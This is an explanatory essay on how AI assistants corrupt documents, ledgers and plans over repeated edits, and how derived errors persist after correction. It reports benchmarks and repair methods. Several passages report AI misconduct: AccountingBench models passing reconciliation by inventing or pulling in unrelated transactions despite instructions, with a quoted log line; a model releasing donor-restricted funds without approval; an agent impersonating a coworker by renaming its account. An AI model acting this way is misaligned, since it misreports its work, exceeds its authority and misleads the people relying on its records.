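Other tests of work in several rounds had mixed results. *EvoGenUI-Bench* (2026) had models build and revise a user interface over five turns. Claude Opus 4.7 passed all five in 37.3% of tasks, compared with the 23.4% expected if failures were independent, and the other seven models also beat the independence estimate. As in DELEGATE-52, failures seem to cluster in the harder tasks. In *EvoCode-Bench* (2026), by contrast, coding agents' pass rates fell from 46.7% in the first round to 7.7% in the tenth. Results on single rounds stayed at 52% to 57% from the third round to the eighth, so the agents were increasingly failing because of problems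 inherited from their own earlier work, not simply because the later rounds were harder.

A project plan is more like the coding test than like DELEGATE-52, which deliberately uses edits that don't depend on each other. In a project plan, a subcontractor's booking depends on the delivery date. The entries in a month-by-month bookkeeping test are also linked, because each month's closing balance becomes the next month's opening balance.

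### Longer files, extra files and harder edits

Laban and colleagues also tested GPT 5.4 on versions of five documents that differed in length. After one round trip, the score was 97.3 for versions of about 1,000 tokens and 90.1 for versions of about 10,000. After ten, the scores were 91.4 and 59.9. Each additional 1,000 tokens lowered the score by about 0.7 points after one round trip and 3.6 after ten. They call this a snowball effect, which seems too strong for a loss that grew fivefold over ten times as many round trips. But a consultant's notes can exceed 10,000 tokens within a few months, and anyone who judged the risk from one edit of a short file would greatly underestimate it.

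Distractor files had a similar delayed effect. Removing them raised GPT 5.4's score by 0.4 points after one round trip and by 6.3 after ten. An assistant that loads a whole client folder to change one plan may be doing this extra damage to the plan at every edit.

The kind of document also mattered. In single round trips with GPT 5.2, science and engineering files scored 97.3 on average, structured records (which include ledgers) 91.5, and everyday documents 89.9. Repetitive and numerical files generally fared better than prose, but rows and columns clearly aren't enough to protect a ledger. Edits that reorganise a whole file, such as splitting, merging or sorting items into categories, were somewhat riskier than local wording changes, although the correlations were weak.

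### Rewriting the whole file or changing one line

In the main test, the model received every file as text and wrote out the full edited version. Laban and colleagues also gave four GPT models tools to read, write and delete files and run Python code, so that they could change one line and leave the rest alone. All four did worse with tools, by about 6 points on average. GPT 5.4 ended at 68.3 with tools and 71.5 without.

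In the Hacker News discussion of *LLMs corrupt your documents when you delegate*, the software developer Simon Willison objected that reading a file and writing it back is the same risky rewrite with an extra step. Coding assistants usually have a command that replaces one passage, and the paper's setup had none. The objection is a good one, because GPT 5.4 wrote out whole files about half the time even though it could have used code. *DocOps* (2026), a test of agents on document work, also found that success rates depended heavily on the tool setup. Another participant in the thread, who builds coding tools, doubted that search-and-replace is any more accurate than a full rewrite.

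*Don't Let the Model Write the YAML* (2026) compared the options on configuration files for cloud software, with edits that changed a single setting:

- When a small model rewrote the whole file, 97.6% of its outputs altered an unrelated line.
- When models wrote a patch, a list of lines to remove and add, 14% to 20% of the patches that the software applied produced a wrong file without any error message.
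- When a model named only the setting and its new value, and an ordinary program made the change, all 415 runs were correct.

Rewriting a file and letting the model write its own patch are both risky. The safe option kept the model from handling the file's text at all. This works well for changing a date or amount, but sorting a year of expenses into categories requires judgement about every line. Laban and colleagues excluded edits that a short program could do on its own.

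Software can also check an edit before keeping it. *RevGuard* (2026) describes a system that specifies in advance what an edit may change and what it must preserve. In a controlled test, it let through none of the faults, while coarse patching without that protection let through more than a hundred per set of tests. Such checks are better at protecting the rest of the file than at ensuring that the edit itself is correct. In *PatchWrite* (2026), where one-line changes to a manuscript have to pass automatic checks, 84.9% of the accepted changes in the final version fully repaired the fault they targeted.

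### From missing entries to altered ones

Weaker models mostly lose content, while stronger ones mostly alter it. To separate the two, Laban and colleagues counted the items in each file before and after a round trip. If a ledger of 100 entries comes back with 90 and a score of 0.70, the missing entries account for 0.10 of the 0.30 drop in score and wrong content for the other 0.20.

By this count, deletion caused 70% to 73% of the damage from GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano but 22% to 27% of the damage from Claude 4.6 Opus and Sonnet. The count can miss a deleted entry if the model also invented one. In a separate classification of individual failures, the share of deletions varied less between models, from 28% to 43%. In both analyses, the strongest Claude model mainly altered content.

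Fewer errors can still mean more unnoticed ones if the remaining errors are hard enough to see. Someone checking a plan is likely to ask why it shrank from four pages to three. But if the plan keeps its length and headings and has two subcontractors' dates swapped, it looks fine until someone compares it with an older copy. Laban and colleagues didn't test whether people notice such errors.

### How far the results apply

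After the paper attracted wide attention, its authors published a clarification, Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. It describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test of long delegated work with little human checking between steps. The tool setup was simplified, and the results don't measure deployed products, task success or what users experience. According to the clarification, production systems can reduce the damage with repeated verification and specialised tools.

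These limits are real, but Microsoft gives no figures for how much the additional safeguards help, and it sells products that use them. The original paper also lists reasons the test could understate the problem: real files are often longer, projects involve more than 20 edits, and users give vaguer instructions. The study had no human baseline, so it doesn't show whether a person would do better.

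Human oversight can also introduce errors, because a reviewer can be wrong. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tested agents whose users falsely told them that correct work contained an error. In one case, a finance employee pasted in a line with the false claim that the approved dollar-to-euro rate had moved from 0.92 to 0.88. The company's records listed 0.92 as the approved rate, but GPT-5.6 Sol had the file changed anyway. The model damaged correct work this way in 35% of its runs.

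The DELEGATE-52 scores are probably out of date. The newest model in the test, GPT 5.4, dates from March 2026. Scores in the GPT family rose from 14.7 for GPT 4o to 71.5 in 16 months, so the leading models of December 2026 may well do much better. No one appears to have published a rerun with them.

The most closely related results for newer models are mixed. In Snorkel AI's *Software Engineering* benchmark, where agents keep extending the same code, the leading entries from GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 passed the strictest check at 14% to 16% of checkpoints and a check of core functions at 66% to 74%. That benchmark measures whether code works and is tidy, which isn't the same as preserving a document. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) tested models with a guessing game in which one wrong answer makes all later questions useless. Five leading models answered wrongly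 in at most 3.5% of rounds, but Claude Opus 5 did in 3.3% to 20.8%, so a recent release date doesn't guarantee a low error rate per step.

A higher score on DELEGATE-52 would be little evidence of accurate provenance in any case, because the benchmark measures content, not origin. It treats the starting document as correct. If the consultant's plan already lists 14 March under "Decisions", a model that preserves the line through ten round trips gets full marks for it. If the line starts under "Proposals" and an edit moves it, the score falls by at most one line's worth, and not at all if the parser ignores headings. In all but a very short plan, that is far less than the 10 points that define a critical failure. The finding that a few large failures cause most of the damage therefore applies to content. Provenance errors could still accumulate one line at a time with little effect on the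 score.

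## Why a balanced ledger can still be wrong

Unlike a project plan, a ledger has a built-in test of its entries. In double-entry bookkeeping, every transaction is recorded twice, as a debit to one account and an equal credit to another. When the consultant buys a €90 train ticket, the bookkeeper debits the travel account €90 and credits the bank account €90. At the end of the month, the bookkeeper lists the balance of every account in a trial balance, a procedure much like one Luca Pacioli described in 1494. If the total debits and credits differ, at least one entry is wrong.

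Equal debit and credit totals don't prove that the individual balances are right. If debits count as positive and credits as negative, each transaction adds up to zero, and so does the whole ledger. A ledger with 50 accounts has 50 balances, but the trial balance tests only one equation, b₁ + b₂ + … + b₅₀ = 0. Moving €600 from one expense account to another changes two balances but not the sum. Most accounting software also rejects entries whose two sides differ, so a ledger kept in such software will balance even if the assistant has misread every receipt.

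| Error | Example | Why the totals still agree |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Nobody records the train ticket | Both halves are missing |
| Wrong account | A laptop goes under office supplies instead of equipment | The debit is in the wrong place but has the right size |
| Wrong customer or supplier | One client's payment clears another client's invoice | The total that clients owe is right |
| Wrong amount on both sides | A €480 receipt goes in as €840 | Debit and credit are both €360 too high |
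| Errors that cancel | Travel is €50 too high and software €50 too low | The two differences add up to zero |

Most provenance errors belong in this table. It already includes a taxi ride posted to the wrong client's account. An assistant that posts an estimate as an actual cost enters the same wrong amount as both a debit and a credit. An entry that cites a booking confirmation instead of the hotel's invoice may not change any balance. *FinVerify* (2026), which presents a checking system for financial agents, discusses "right number, wrong account" errors, where a figure passes a check of its value but belongs to a different company, period or unit.

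### One payment under the wrong client

Suppose the consultant runs a course for a school and pays a designer €600 for the handouts, including €100 of value added tax (VAT). The school has agreed to reimburse such costs. The course is exempt from VAT, so in this example the consultant can't reclaim the tax on the handouts. Another client, a retailer, pays a fixed fee for work that isn't exempt. The assistant books the designer's invoice to the retailer.

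If the books held nothing before this except €10,000 of the consultant's capital in the bank, they now look like this:

| Account | Correct balance | Balance in the ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | €9,400 debit | €9,400 debit |
| Costs for the school | €600 debit | €0 |
| Costs for the retailer | €0 | €500 debit |
| VAT to reclaim | €0 | €100 debit |
| Capital | €10,000 credit | €10,000 credit |
| Total debits and total credits | €10,000 each | €10,000 each |

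The trial balance is fine, and the bank balance is correct to the cent. But the assistant bases the school's invoice on the costs recorded for the school, so the invoice is €600 too low, and the school has little reason to complain. The next VAT return claims €100 too much. The retailer's project also looks €500 more expensive than it was, which may push up the consultant's next quote.

A month later, the designer sends another €600 invoice for the course. An assistant that classifies payments by precedent finds one earlier payment to this designer, recorded under the retailer, and books the new one there too. After three such months, the consultant has failed to bill the school for €1,800 and has overclaimed €300 of VAT.

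### AccountingBench

In July 2025, the AI company Penrose tested whether this kind of drift happens with real books. Its benchmark, AccountingBench, used a year of bank, card, payroll and customer-payment data from a software company. Models had to close the books each month by categorising the transactions, making any adjustments and reconciling the accounts before moving on.

They started with the company's list of accounts and eight months of earlier transactions as a guide. Each month, the model began with an empty context and used tools to look up past decisions and comments, so errors could reach later months only through the records.

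Claude 4 and Grok 4 began within 1% of the accountants' figures, according to Penrose's announcement, which frontpage reproduces from the forum Hacker News. Errors then built up in every model's books, and later in the year balances were more than 15% off.

In a longer thread on frontpage, the Penrose team explained how one month's errors affected the next. A model might find that a bank account's opening balance in its ledger differed from the bank statement by more than $100,000. It then tended to do nothing, or to make a quick first pass without removing duplicates, which made the following month even harder. The team attributed the good first month partly to clean opening balances and partly to similar past transactions whose treatment the models could copy. Both advantages shrank as the models' own entries accumulated.

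The models still passed their monthly reconciliation checks, which required them to explain any difference between the ledger and the bank statement. According to Penrose's write-up, as participants in the thread quoted it, models could pass by inventing transactions or pulling in unrelated ones. One model wrote in its log, "Let me just find a historical transaction that would make up the difference". Even if that transaction was real and its amount correct, using it to explain an unrelated difference is a provenance error. Penrose had told the models not to game the checks, which helped at first, but they eventually ignored the instruction.

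One participant pointed out that people do something similar. Accountants use the term "plug" for an unsupported amount that forces two records to agree, and they tolerate small plugs when finding the cause would cost more than it's worth. If the accountant labels the plug, the next reader can at least see the difference, whereas an invented transaction, or a real one in the wrong place, hides it.

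AccountingBench covered one company, and the models it tested are now well over a year old. Penrose ran each experiment three times and charted only the most accurate run, so typical results were probably worse than the published ones.

### What stronger models changed

There seems to be no later run of AccountingBench, but models have become much better at short accounting tasks. Barton (2026), in *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, compared Claude Opus 5 with 12 licensed accountants on four simplified month-end tasks. The model scored 100% in all 20 attempts, each in under ten minutes, while the accountants averaged about 37%. Eighteen months earlier, the best models had scored below the accountants' average.

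The accountants worked without colleagues or any knowledge of the company, and one overlooked number could ruin a score. The people who wrote the tasks had expected a junior accountant to score about 30%. Barton works for Mercor, which sells data and evaluations to AI developers, but openly says that the tasks favoured what models do best.

The tasks came from a harder benchmark that Mercor built with Ramp, a seller of finance software. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) has 160 tasks in ten fictional companies, each frozen at the end of a month. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the grading criteria, and no model completed more than 2.6% of the tasks correctly in all eight attempts. Mercor and Ramp chose tasks on which three earlier models did badly, which probably lowers the scores, and newer models have since come out.

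The failures are more informative than the scores. In 74 failures by the three best models, the models usually found the right documents and often calculated the right intermediate figures, then used the wrong basis, source or authorisation in a later step. None of the failures came from misusing a tool. Claude Fable 5, for example, treated a program director's report as a donor's written permission and released $15,000 that the donor had restricted. The entry for such a release balances, but it has the same fault as the 14 March decision in the consultant's plan, since in both cases the person whose approval mattered hadn't given it.

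In another case, two records agreed but were both wrong. Muse Spark 1.1 had to reconcile a law firm's list of costs advanced for clients with the matching account in the firm's ledger. Both showed $0.00, and the model reported that they reconciled. But the firm had booked $23,500 in contract lawyers' fees as an ordinary expense when they belonged in that account. The model had retrieved the bills but had not opened the addendum that determined how to treat them. It took the zero balance as evidence that nothing needed correcting.

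Other tests from late 2026 also suggest that models now make fewer mechanical mistakes but still make errors about what a figure refers to. *MBABench-2.0* (2026) had agents build financial spreadsheets. Misreadings and poor professional judgement caused 85% of the failed attempts by Claude and GPT agents, while faults in building or delivering the spreadsheet caused 13%. For the weaker agents, the shares were 52% and 47%. The stronger agents' larger share doesn't by itself mean that they made more misreadings, but they didn't make fewer.

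*DeepFinance* (Sonwalkar, 2026) tests models on private equity and investment banking tasks that take a professional 27 hours on average. GPT-6 Astra met 57.6% of the criteria. Leading models often calculated correctly from the wrong inputs, an error that a trial balance does not detect.

*FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models cite the wrong documents in journal entries. It gave models bundles of invented invoices, contracts and bank statements, and asked for entries that cited their supporting documents. Of the entries where Gemini 3 Flash got the accounts and amount right, 52% cited the wrong documents. Stronger instructions about citations lowered that share by only 1.4 percentage points.

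The scoring required the exact set of documents, so an entry that cited the right invoice but left out a supporting contract also counted as wrong. The share of entries with a plainly false source must therefore be lower than the share scored as wrong. A stronger model might also do better, but anyone who checked only accounts and amounts would have passed all of these entries.

Vendors' own tests need more caution. In *GLM 5.2 is (nearly) as accurate as a human book-keeper* (Kurkiewicz, 2026), a model prepared a quarterly British VAT return from 59 transactions, and the net tax came within 7 pence of the human version. Kurkiewicz's company makes the accounting software used in the test. People also gave the model notes on circumstances it couldn't infer from the bank feed and receipts. For the designer's €600, such a note would have included the fact that the handouts were for the school,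 which was the one thing the assistant got wrong.

Simulations of whole businesses run for much longer, but most of them score money rather than the accuracy of the books. In *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), Vending Times reported that Claude Opus 5 finished a simulated year with an average balance of $11,182, ahead of two competing models. In *YC-Bench*, where models run a startup for a year, scratchpad use was the strongest predictor of success. Models had to rely on their own notes because the scratchpad was the only way to keep information once earlier text had dropped out of context.

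*Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026) tested eleven models on running a simulated lending company for up to 132 months. They could choose to close the books, which human experts did in 94.3% of months and the models did in 19.3% on average. The models date from early 2026 or before, and several were small. But a model that rarely reconciles its books has few chances to find an old error, even if it handles individual entries well.

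### Checks against someone else's record

Reconciliation compares a ledger with a record somebody else keeps. It can catch errors that the trial balance can't, although each comparison covers only part of the books.

| Check | What the bookkeeper compares | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank reconciliation | The ledger's bank account with the bank's statement | Missing or invented payments, wrong amounts | A real payment under the wrong client or expense |
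| Supplier statement | The ledger's account for a supplier with the supplier's own list | Invoices and payments booked to the wrong supplier | Which client the purchase was for |
| Three-way match | The order, the delivery record and the invoice | Wrong goods, quantities and prices, and the wrong client if the order names one | Purchases without an order, and details the order leaves out |

The designer's €600 passes the first two checks because the bank did pay it and the designer's statement lists it. Only the order would reveal the error. In a one-person business, the order may be an email in which the consultant asks for handouts for the school. An assistant that compares the invoice with that email will find the right client. But if the order is missing and the assistant recreates it from its own ledger, it will copy the retailer's name into it.

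Incoming payments are somewhat easier to check. If the assistant credits the school's payment to the retailer's account, the school will eventually get a reminder for an invoice it has already paid, and it will object.

The table follows from what each document contains, but there is little direct evidence on how well these checks work for books that an AI system keeps. Trading firms compare their books with their broker's records every day, but *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of AI trading agents, found no study that deliberately introduced errors into an agent's books and then made this comparison. The survey does describe an experiment in which small changes to an agent's portfolio ledger led to large losses without setting off its risk controls.

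A bank statement is also a weaker safeguard when the assistant may choose how to explain a difference. Suppose 20 unmatched transactions add up to €10,000. They can form about a million combinations (2²⁰ = 1,048,576), and there are about a million possible totals between zero and €10,000, counted in cents, so on average each total has roughly one combination. If the assistant can search freely, it will often find unrelated transactions that account for the difference exactly.

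Errors are much less likely to go unnoticed when the assistant matches each line of the statement by date, amount and payee than when it matches only totals. The assistant should also report what it can't match, rather than being required to bring the difference to zero.

Feedback about totals can have a similar side effect. Tumpati and colleagues ran each model's entries through a fixed ledger program and showed the model where the result disagreed with its balance sheet. After one revision, the share of exactly correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points in three model families. But smaller models became worse at recognising bundles whose documents contradicted each other, which they should have flagged without producing a balance sheet. Detection fell by 13 to 52 points. Perhaps being asked to repair the totals made the models more inclined to produce a balance sheet anyway.

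Partly for this reason, firms have traditionally had one person prepare the books and another check them. New products can put both jobs in one system. In June 2026, the accounting software company Digits launched a product that books, reconciles and reviews transactions as they enter the ledger, as Bramwell (2026) reported in *Digits Unveils Agentic Close for Accounting Firms*. Such a system can still catch a misattribution if its review step checks entries against the order or the bank's own data. If the review uses only the ledger and the notes behind it, the designer's payment will look like every other cost of the retailer's project.

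## How a wrong entry survives its own correction

Suppose the consultant notices that the designer's first €600 invoice is filed under the retailer and moves it to the school. The two later invoices stay under the retailer, because the assistant copied the classification and kept no link to the payment it came from. The VAT claims and the quote based on the retailer's inflated costs don't change either.

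All of these are derived records, which the assistant computed from earlier entries. A stale conclusion is a derived record that the assistant still stores and uses, although it is wrong given the corrected facts. Ding and colleagues find that memory systems mostly treat an update as a local edit, so conclusions drawn from a fact's old value can remain in memory after the fact is corrected.

### How one error becomes eleven

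The longer an error goes uncaught, the more records there are to fix. As a toy example, suppose one record is contaminated and each contaminated record leads, on average, to half a new one per month. After t months there are 1.5ᵗ contaminated records, which is 1.5 after one month, 3.4 after three and 11.4 after six.

The rate of one half is made up, and the formula leaves out a lot. It assumes that each copy leads to as many new records as the original does. If the assistant drew only on the original entry, there would be 1 + 6 × 0.5 = 4 records after six months. The formula also leaves out that many records derived from a wrong entry are correct. If only a quarter of the new records inherited the error, the rate would fall to one eighth and the total after six months would be about 2.

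The formula also doesn't account for people who notice the error, or for projects that end. Most wrong entries probably produce no others, while a few that feed monthly reports or recurring invoices produce dozens. The calculation can't predict how many wrong entries a real ledger will contain. It does show that once the assistant starts making copies of copies, the number of wrong entries grows more than proportionally with the delay in correcting the first one.

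### What a stale conclusion does to later answers

Chae and colleagues measured the effect in 50 simulated episodes. In each one, an assistant monitoring a supply chain received 24 facts, one per step, such as whether a port was open or a supplier was late. Six were wrong. The companies and ports had invented names, so the models couldn't rely on their training. As the facts came in, a model answered yes-or-no questions that combined them under stated rules, and it stored each answer for later use. Twenty steps after a fact arrived, a program checked it and replaced it if it was wrong.

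After the source was corrected, 49 episodes still had at least one stale conclusion in memory. On 462 questions asked in those episodes, accuracy was 0.907 with the stale conclusion left in place and 0.996 with it removed, or about 43 wrong answers compared with 2. Replacing the stale conclusion with an unrelated one of the same form and length gave 0.991, so the errors came from the conclusion's content and not from the extra text.

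Chae and colleagues tested audit delays (the time between writing an entry and checking it) of 2, 5, 10 and 20 steps. With longer delays, the models had built more conclusions on each error before the check, and correcting only the source entry did increasingly worse than also repairing the records derived from it. At 20 steps, correcting only the source left 0.22 more wrong answers per episode for GPT-5.6 Luna and 0.14 more for DeepSeek-Flash. These figures come from 25 episodes and have wide margins of error (0.04 to 0.40 for Luna). Each step is the arrival of one fact, so the delays can't be converted into days or months.

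The harm was larger in a public test where each answer requires several successive look-ups. In 38 questions, a later update made a stored intermediate answer wrong. Luna got 55% of these right with the old intermediate answer in memory and 92% when it had never stored one. DeepSeek-Flash got 76% and 97%. On questions where the intermediate answer stayed valid, storing it made almost no difference. Neither model is among the strongest of late 2026, and Luna ran at low reasoning effort, so a better model might more often notice that a stored conclusion contradicts the facts beside it.

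Stale conclusions also affect what agents do. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, gave agents a memory that held both a revoked company policy and its replacement. One revoked policy allowed a software release with a single reviewer. When an agent followed the revoked policy, the researchers saved its decision to the same memory and then blocked the policy itself from all later searches.

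In the runs without a saved decision, this block had prevented every wrong action. With the decision saved directly as a record, new agents on related tasks took the wrong action in 72% to 83% of runs. When the decision went through the memory system's normal intake, they did so in 7.5% to 12.8% of runs, mostly because the system kept only 12% of the decisions. An assistant that writes "Subcontractor booked for 13 March" into a plan is closer to saving the decision directly. Keeping a careful list of decisions is usually good practice, but it can preserve an error if the list doesn't link each decision to its grounds.

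Existing memory products don't seem to trace these links much. In *MEMOREPAIR*, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) corrected source records in six memory systems, including Mem0 and Graphiti, and found that 76.5% to 90.1% of the affected records remained in use. None of the six was designed to withdraw derived records, so the result mainly reflects a missing feature rather than a poorly working one.

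### Which records need repair

Redoing everything that used a wrong fact would be wasteful. Chae and colleagues distinguish three sets: everything derived from the fact, everything whose right answer changes when the fact is corrected, and everything whose stored version is now wrong. The sets overlap, but none can substitute for another.

Suppose that the consultant changes the delivery date in the plan from 14 March back to 7 March. The assistant has derived four records from the date:

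| Derived record | Does the right answer change? | Is the stored version wrong after the correction? |
|---|---|---|
| The subcontractor starts on 13 March, the day before delivery | Yes, to 6 March | Yes |
| The software licence, which ends in April, covers the delivery | No | No |
| The invoice goes out on delivery day, still listed as 7 March because the assistant forgot to move it | Yes, from 14 March to 7 March | No, the earlier slip happens to make it right |
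| The meeting room, free until 20 March, isn't available for the delivery | No, it was free on both dates | Yes, the assistant got this wrong from the start |

Only the subcontractor's start date and the meeting room need fixing. Most derived conclusions in the tests didn't need fixing either. In 2,630 cases, DeepSeek-Flash had derived a conclusion from a fact that was later corrected, and the correction changed the right answer in 682 of them, about a quarter. DeepSeek-Flash had made no mistakes when it first wrote its conclusions, so the same 682 were stale. Luna had made a few, so its stale conclusions differed slightly from those whose right answer had changed.

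This also explains why deleting all the derived records is a poor repair. When Chae and colleagues withdrew every record derived from a corrected fact and recomputed none, they removed the three quarters that were useful along with the quarter that was stale. The models then gave 0.65 to 0.71 wrong answers per episode, no better than the 0.47 to 0.53 without any repair. Recomputing the withdrawn records reduced this to 0.02 or less.

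These sets are about right and wrong answers. To correct a provenance error, an assistant also has to treat "who approved this" as a fact with its own derived records. Suppose the client would have been happy with 14 March. Correcting the entry's origin then doesn't change any date, but the booking also depended on the client's approval, which the client never gave. An assistant that follows links only from changed values would find nothing to repair.

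### Why half the lineage was enough

To find the stale records, an assistant needs to know which records each one was derived from. Chae and colleagues had a language model list the stored items that supported each conclusion. As the chains of reasoning grew from one level to five, the share of all conclusions derived from a corrected fact that these links led to fell from 68% to about 50%. The links still led to 95% to 100% of the stale conclusions.

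Suppose a workshop can go ahead only if the venue is booked and the trainer is free. The assistant's notes say that the venue isn't booked and the trainer is free, so the assistant stores "The workshop can't go ahead" and links this entry only to the venue.

- If the trainer turns out to be busy, no link leads from the trainer to the conclusion, so the assistant leaves it alone. It's still right, because the missing venue is enough to stop the workshop.
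- If the venue turns out to be booked after all, the link leads to the conclusion, and the assistant works it out again from both inputs.

Half the links were enough because the assistant kept the half that determined the answer. Chae and colleagues call a set of inputs a certificate if the conclusion holds as long as those inputs keep their values, whatever happens to the others. They prove that keeping the links to every input in a certificate is enough for repair if the rules stay fixed, the model applied them correctly and it has access to every input when it recomputes. If the stored answer had been "The workshop can go ahead", the certificate would have included both the venue and the trainer, because a change in either could make that answer wrong.

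The models' links contained a certificate for at least 99.8% of the correctly computed conclusions. The same number of links picked at random, with the same overall accuracy, led to only 66% to 68% of the stale conclusions. The usual score for lineage, the share of true links recorded, is therefore a poor predictor of whether a repair will work.

The method breaks down in several situations that matter for ledgers and plans:

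- **Links go missing at random.** When the researchers deleted 10% of the true links, repair reached 85% of the stale conclusions. With half deleted, it reached 37%. In the tests by Zhao, Dai and colleagues, losing just 1% of the links left 17.7% of the affected records in use, probably because one missing link can hide everything downstream of it.
- **The model lacked an input when it wrote the conclusion.** If the search for relevant facts missed each one with a probability of 25%, the recorded links led to only 80% of the stale conclusions. Even perfect links left about 1.5 to 1.8 wrong answers per episode, because the model was partly guessing.
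- **Every input counts.** A total changes when any of its parts changes, so a ledger's "Costs for the retailer" needs a link to every invoice. The same goes for a chain of dates in which each one sets the next.

Keeping any conclusion that had at least one unchanged source also failed completely. Every conclusion had such a source, so the assistant recomputed nothing. The rule makes sense for two independent witnesses to one fact, but a booking needs both the client's approval and a free subcontractor, so one unchanged source isn't enough to keep it.

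Extra links, by contrast, did little harm. Adding false links until they made up a third of the total raised the work from 10 to 18 recomputations per episode, and repair still reached every stale conclusion. Recording too many links therefore seems safer for an assistant than recording too few. Recording them when an entry is written also takes little compute, while having DeepSeek-Flash reconstruct them later took about 100,000 tokens per episode, far more than the more selective repairs saved.

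### From the fault to the first symptom

This experiment included a scheduled check of the wrong facts. A consultant more often starts with a sign of a problem, such as a puzzled email from the client, and has to work backwards to find the error.

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined how long before the symptom a fault can enter. They analysed 95 failed runs in which several AI agents worked together on research questions and programming tasks. In the 88 runs where they could measure it, the fault typically entered 18% of the way through. The symptom came a median of 5.5 steps later, a gap of 67% of the run, and in one case 126 steps later. Part of this gap comes from how they defined the symptom, as the final wrong output or the end of the run, and an attentive reader might have seen an earlier sign.

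*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of coding agents, separates these moments more carefully. People reviewed 1,184 failed runs, starting from a language model's draft annotations. At the median, runs made the decisive error at step 7, passed the last point of recovery at about step 12, and showed no visible sign of trouble until about step 16. The recovery point reflects what the agents managed, not what was possible, and the models date from 2025.

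Both studies cover single tasks. A ledger or project plan lasts for months, and weeks may pass before anything depends on an entry, so the distance in calendar time could be much greater.

In 72% of the runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues analysed, something in the log contradicted the error before the symptom appeared, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but no response fully removed the faulty information. Typically, the agent changed its next action but kept the mistaken belief behind it. The consultant would do the same if they moved the subcontractor's booking but left 14 March under "Decisions", where whoever does the next task will find it.

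Restoring an earlier copy of the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, and the agent would probably have repeated it. Claude, a language model, made these judgements, and people did not systematically check them. In 59% of the runs with human labels, Claude placed the start of the fault within one step of the label, although the labels answered a slightly different question.

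Yesterday's backup won't help the consultant if the wrong entry is three weeks old, because the backup contains it too. Restoring a copy from before the entry would remove the error, but it would also erase three weeks of good records.

### Emails and payments that have already gone out

Even the right backup restores only what the assistant has stored. None of the 95 runs had changed anything in an outside system, so the figure of 35 is probably too optimistic for an assistant that sends emails and pays invoices. Wang, Wen and colleagues describe a different run, in a simulated company, where an agent had to ask a coworker named Alex Turner where some code was. The agent renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and waited for a reply until the run ended. Resetting the agent's memory would not have changed the account's name back.

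A reset can even cause further damage. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) describes how restoring an earlier state can erase the record of an action but not its effect. If the assistant paid the designer on Tuesday and the consultant then restores Monday's copy, the invoice looks unpaid, and the assistant may pay it again.

Only 27 of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues coded for their survey have any way to undo the effects of a bad record. That count covers reverting a stored fact, reversing a half-finished task and undoing an effect in the outside world. The survey considers the last of these even rarer.

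*Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* (2026) allows two ways to handle a payment. The system can hold the payment back until it has safely stored the state that led to it, or compensate for it afterwards. Compensation restores only a rough equivalent of the original situation. A refund, for example, returns the money, but the supplier still knows about the order. *Planarian* (2026) describes a system that works out a compensating action for each outside action it supports and rejects those it can't compensate for. That rule suits a calendar entry, which the assistant can delete. It's much harder to apply to a status report, because the assistant can email a correction but can't make the client forget the original.

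### Spreadsheet errors that outlived their correction

These problems predate AI assistants. In 2010, the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that advanced economies with public debt above 90% of GDP had shrunk by 0.1% a year on average. Politicians who wanted to cut spending cited the work, including Paul Ryan in a budget plan for the US House of Representatives. In 2013, Thomas Herndon, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin obtained the working spreadsheet and found that a formula had left out five countries. When they fixed the formula and changed how the study selected and weighted its data, average growth came to 2.2% a year.

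The spreadsheet error accounted for only about 0.3 percentage points of the difference, and Reinhart and Rogoff acknowledged it while defending their broader conclusion. One bad formula therefore didn't cause austerity, but the case closely resembles the consultant's plan in its provenance. The speeches and budget documents contained the conclusion without the spreadsheet rows behind it, and nobody could find the error from the published average alone. The correction didn't change the documents that had already relied on the old figure.

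Correcting a record may not undo the effects an error has already had outside it. Between 25 September and 2 October 2020, Public Health England left 15,841 positive COVID-19 tests out of the daily case figures because an old spreadsheet format had run out of rows. The laboratories' results were correct, and the people tested had received them. But the contact tracers worked from the incomplete derived data, so they started late on thousands of cases. Adding the missing cases fixed the totals within days, but the tracing had already been delayed.

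In both cases, people relied on a derived number and had no routine for finding everything that depended on a source after it was corrected. The economists at least had critics who wanted to check their work. A small firm's project plan usually has only the people who wrote it and the assistant that keeps it to check for errors.

### Repairing the 14 March entry

Zhao, Dai and colleagues propose first withdrawing the affected records, then rebuilding them from sources that are still valid, checking the results, and only then putting them back into use. Suppose the consultant discovers the 14 March entry after three weeks. By then, the assistant has booked the subcontractor, moved the invoice date and sent the client a status report.

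1. **Correct the source.** The consultant finds the original conversation and restores 7 March as the agreed date. "14 March" goes under "Proposals", with a note that the assistant suggested it and nobody answered.
2. **Withdraw what depends on it.** The assistant marks the booking, the invoice date and the report as unreliable and stops using them. It pauses any emails or payments that rely on them.
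3. **Rebuild in order.** It works out the subcontractor's start date before the subcontractor's payment date, because the second depends on the first. For each record, it uses all the inputs, including ones that the lineage left out.
4. **Check against something outside the plan.** The consultant asks the client which date applies, because the client notes may repeat the error.
5. **Put the checked records back.** Anything the assistant can't rebuild stays withdrawn until a person deals with it.

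Withdrawing first is inconvenient because the assistant can't answer questions about the delivery in the meantime. In tests by Zhao, Dai and colleagues, skipping the withdrawal roughly halved the repair time but left every affected record in use during the repair. After corrections, their method put back only 33% to 45% of the records that looked repairable, so the consultant should expect some work by hand.

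The checks have to cover more than a record's format. When the researchers checked only the format of repaired items, 88.6% of the faulty ones passed. A booking for 13 March can have the right format even if the date is wrong.

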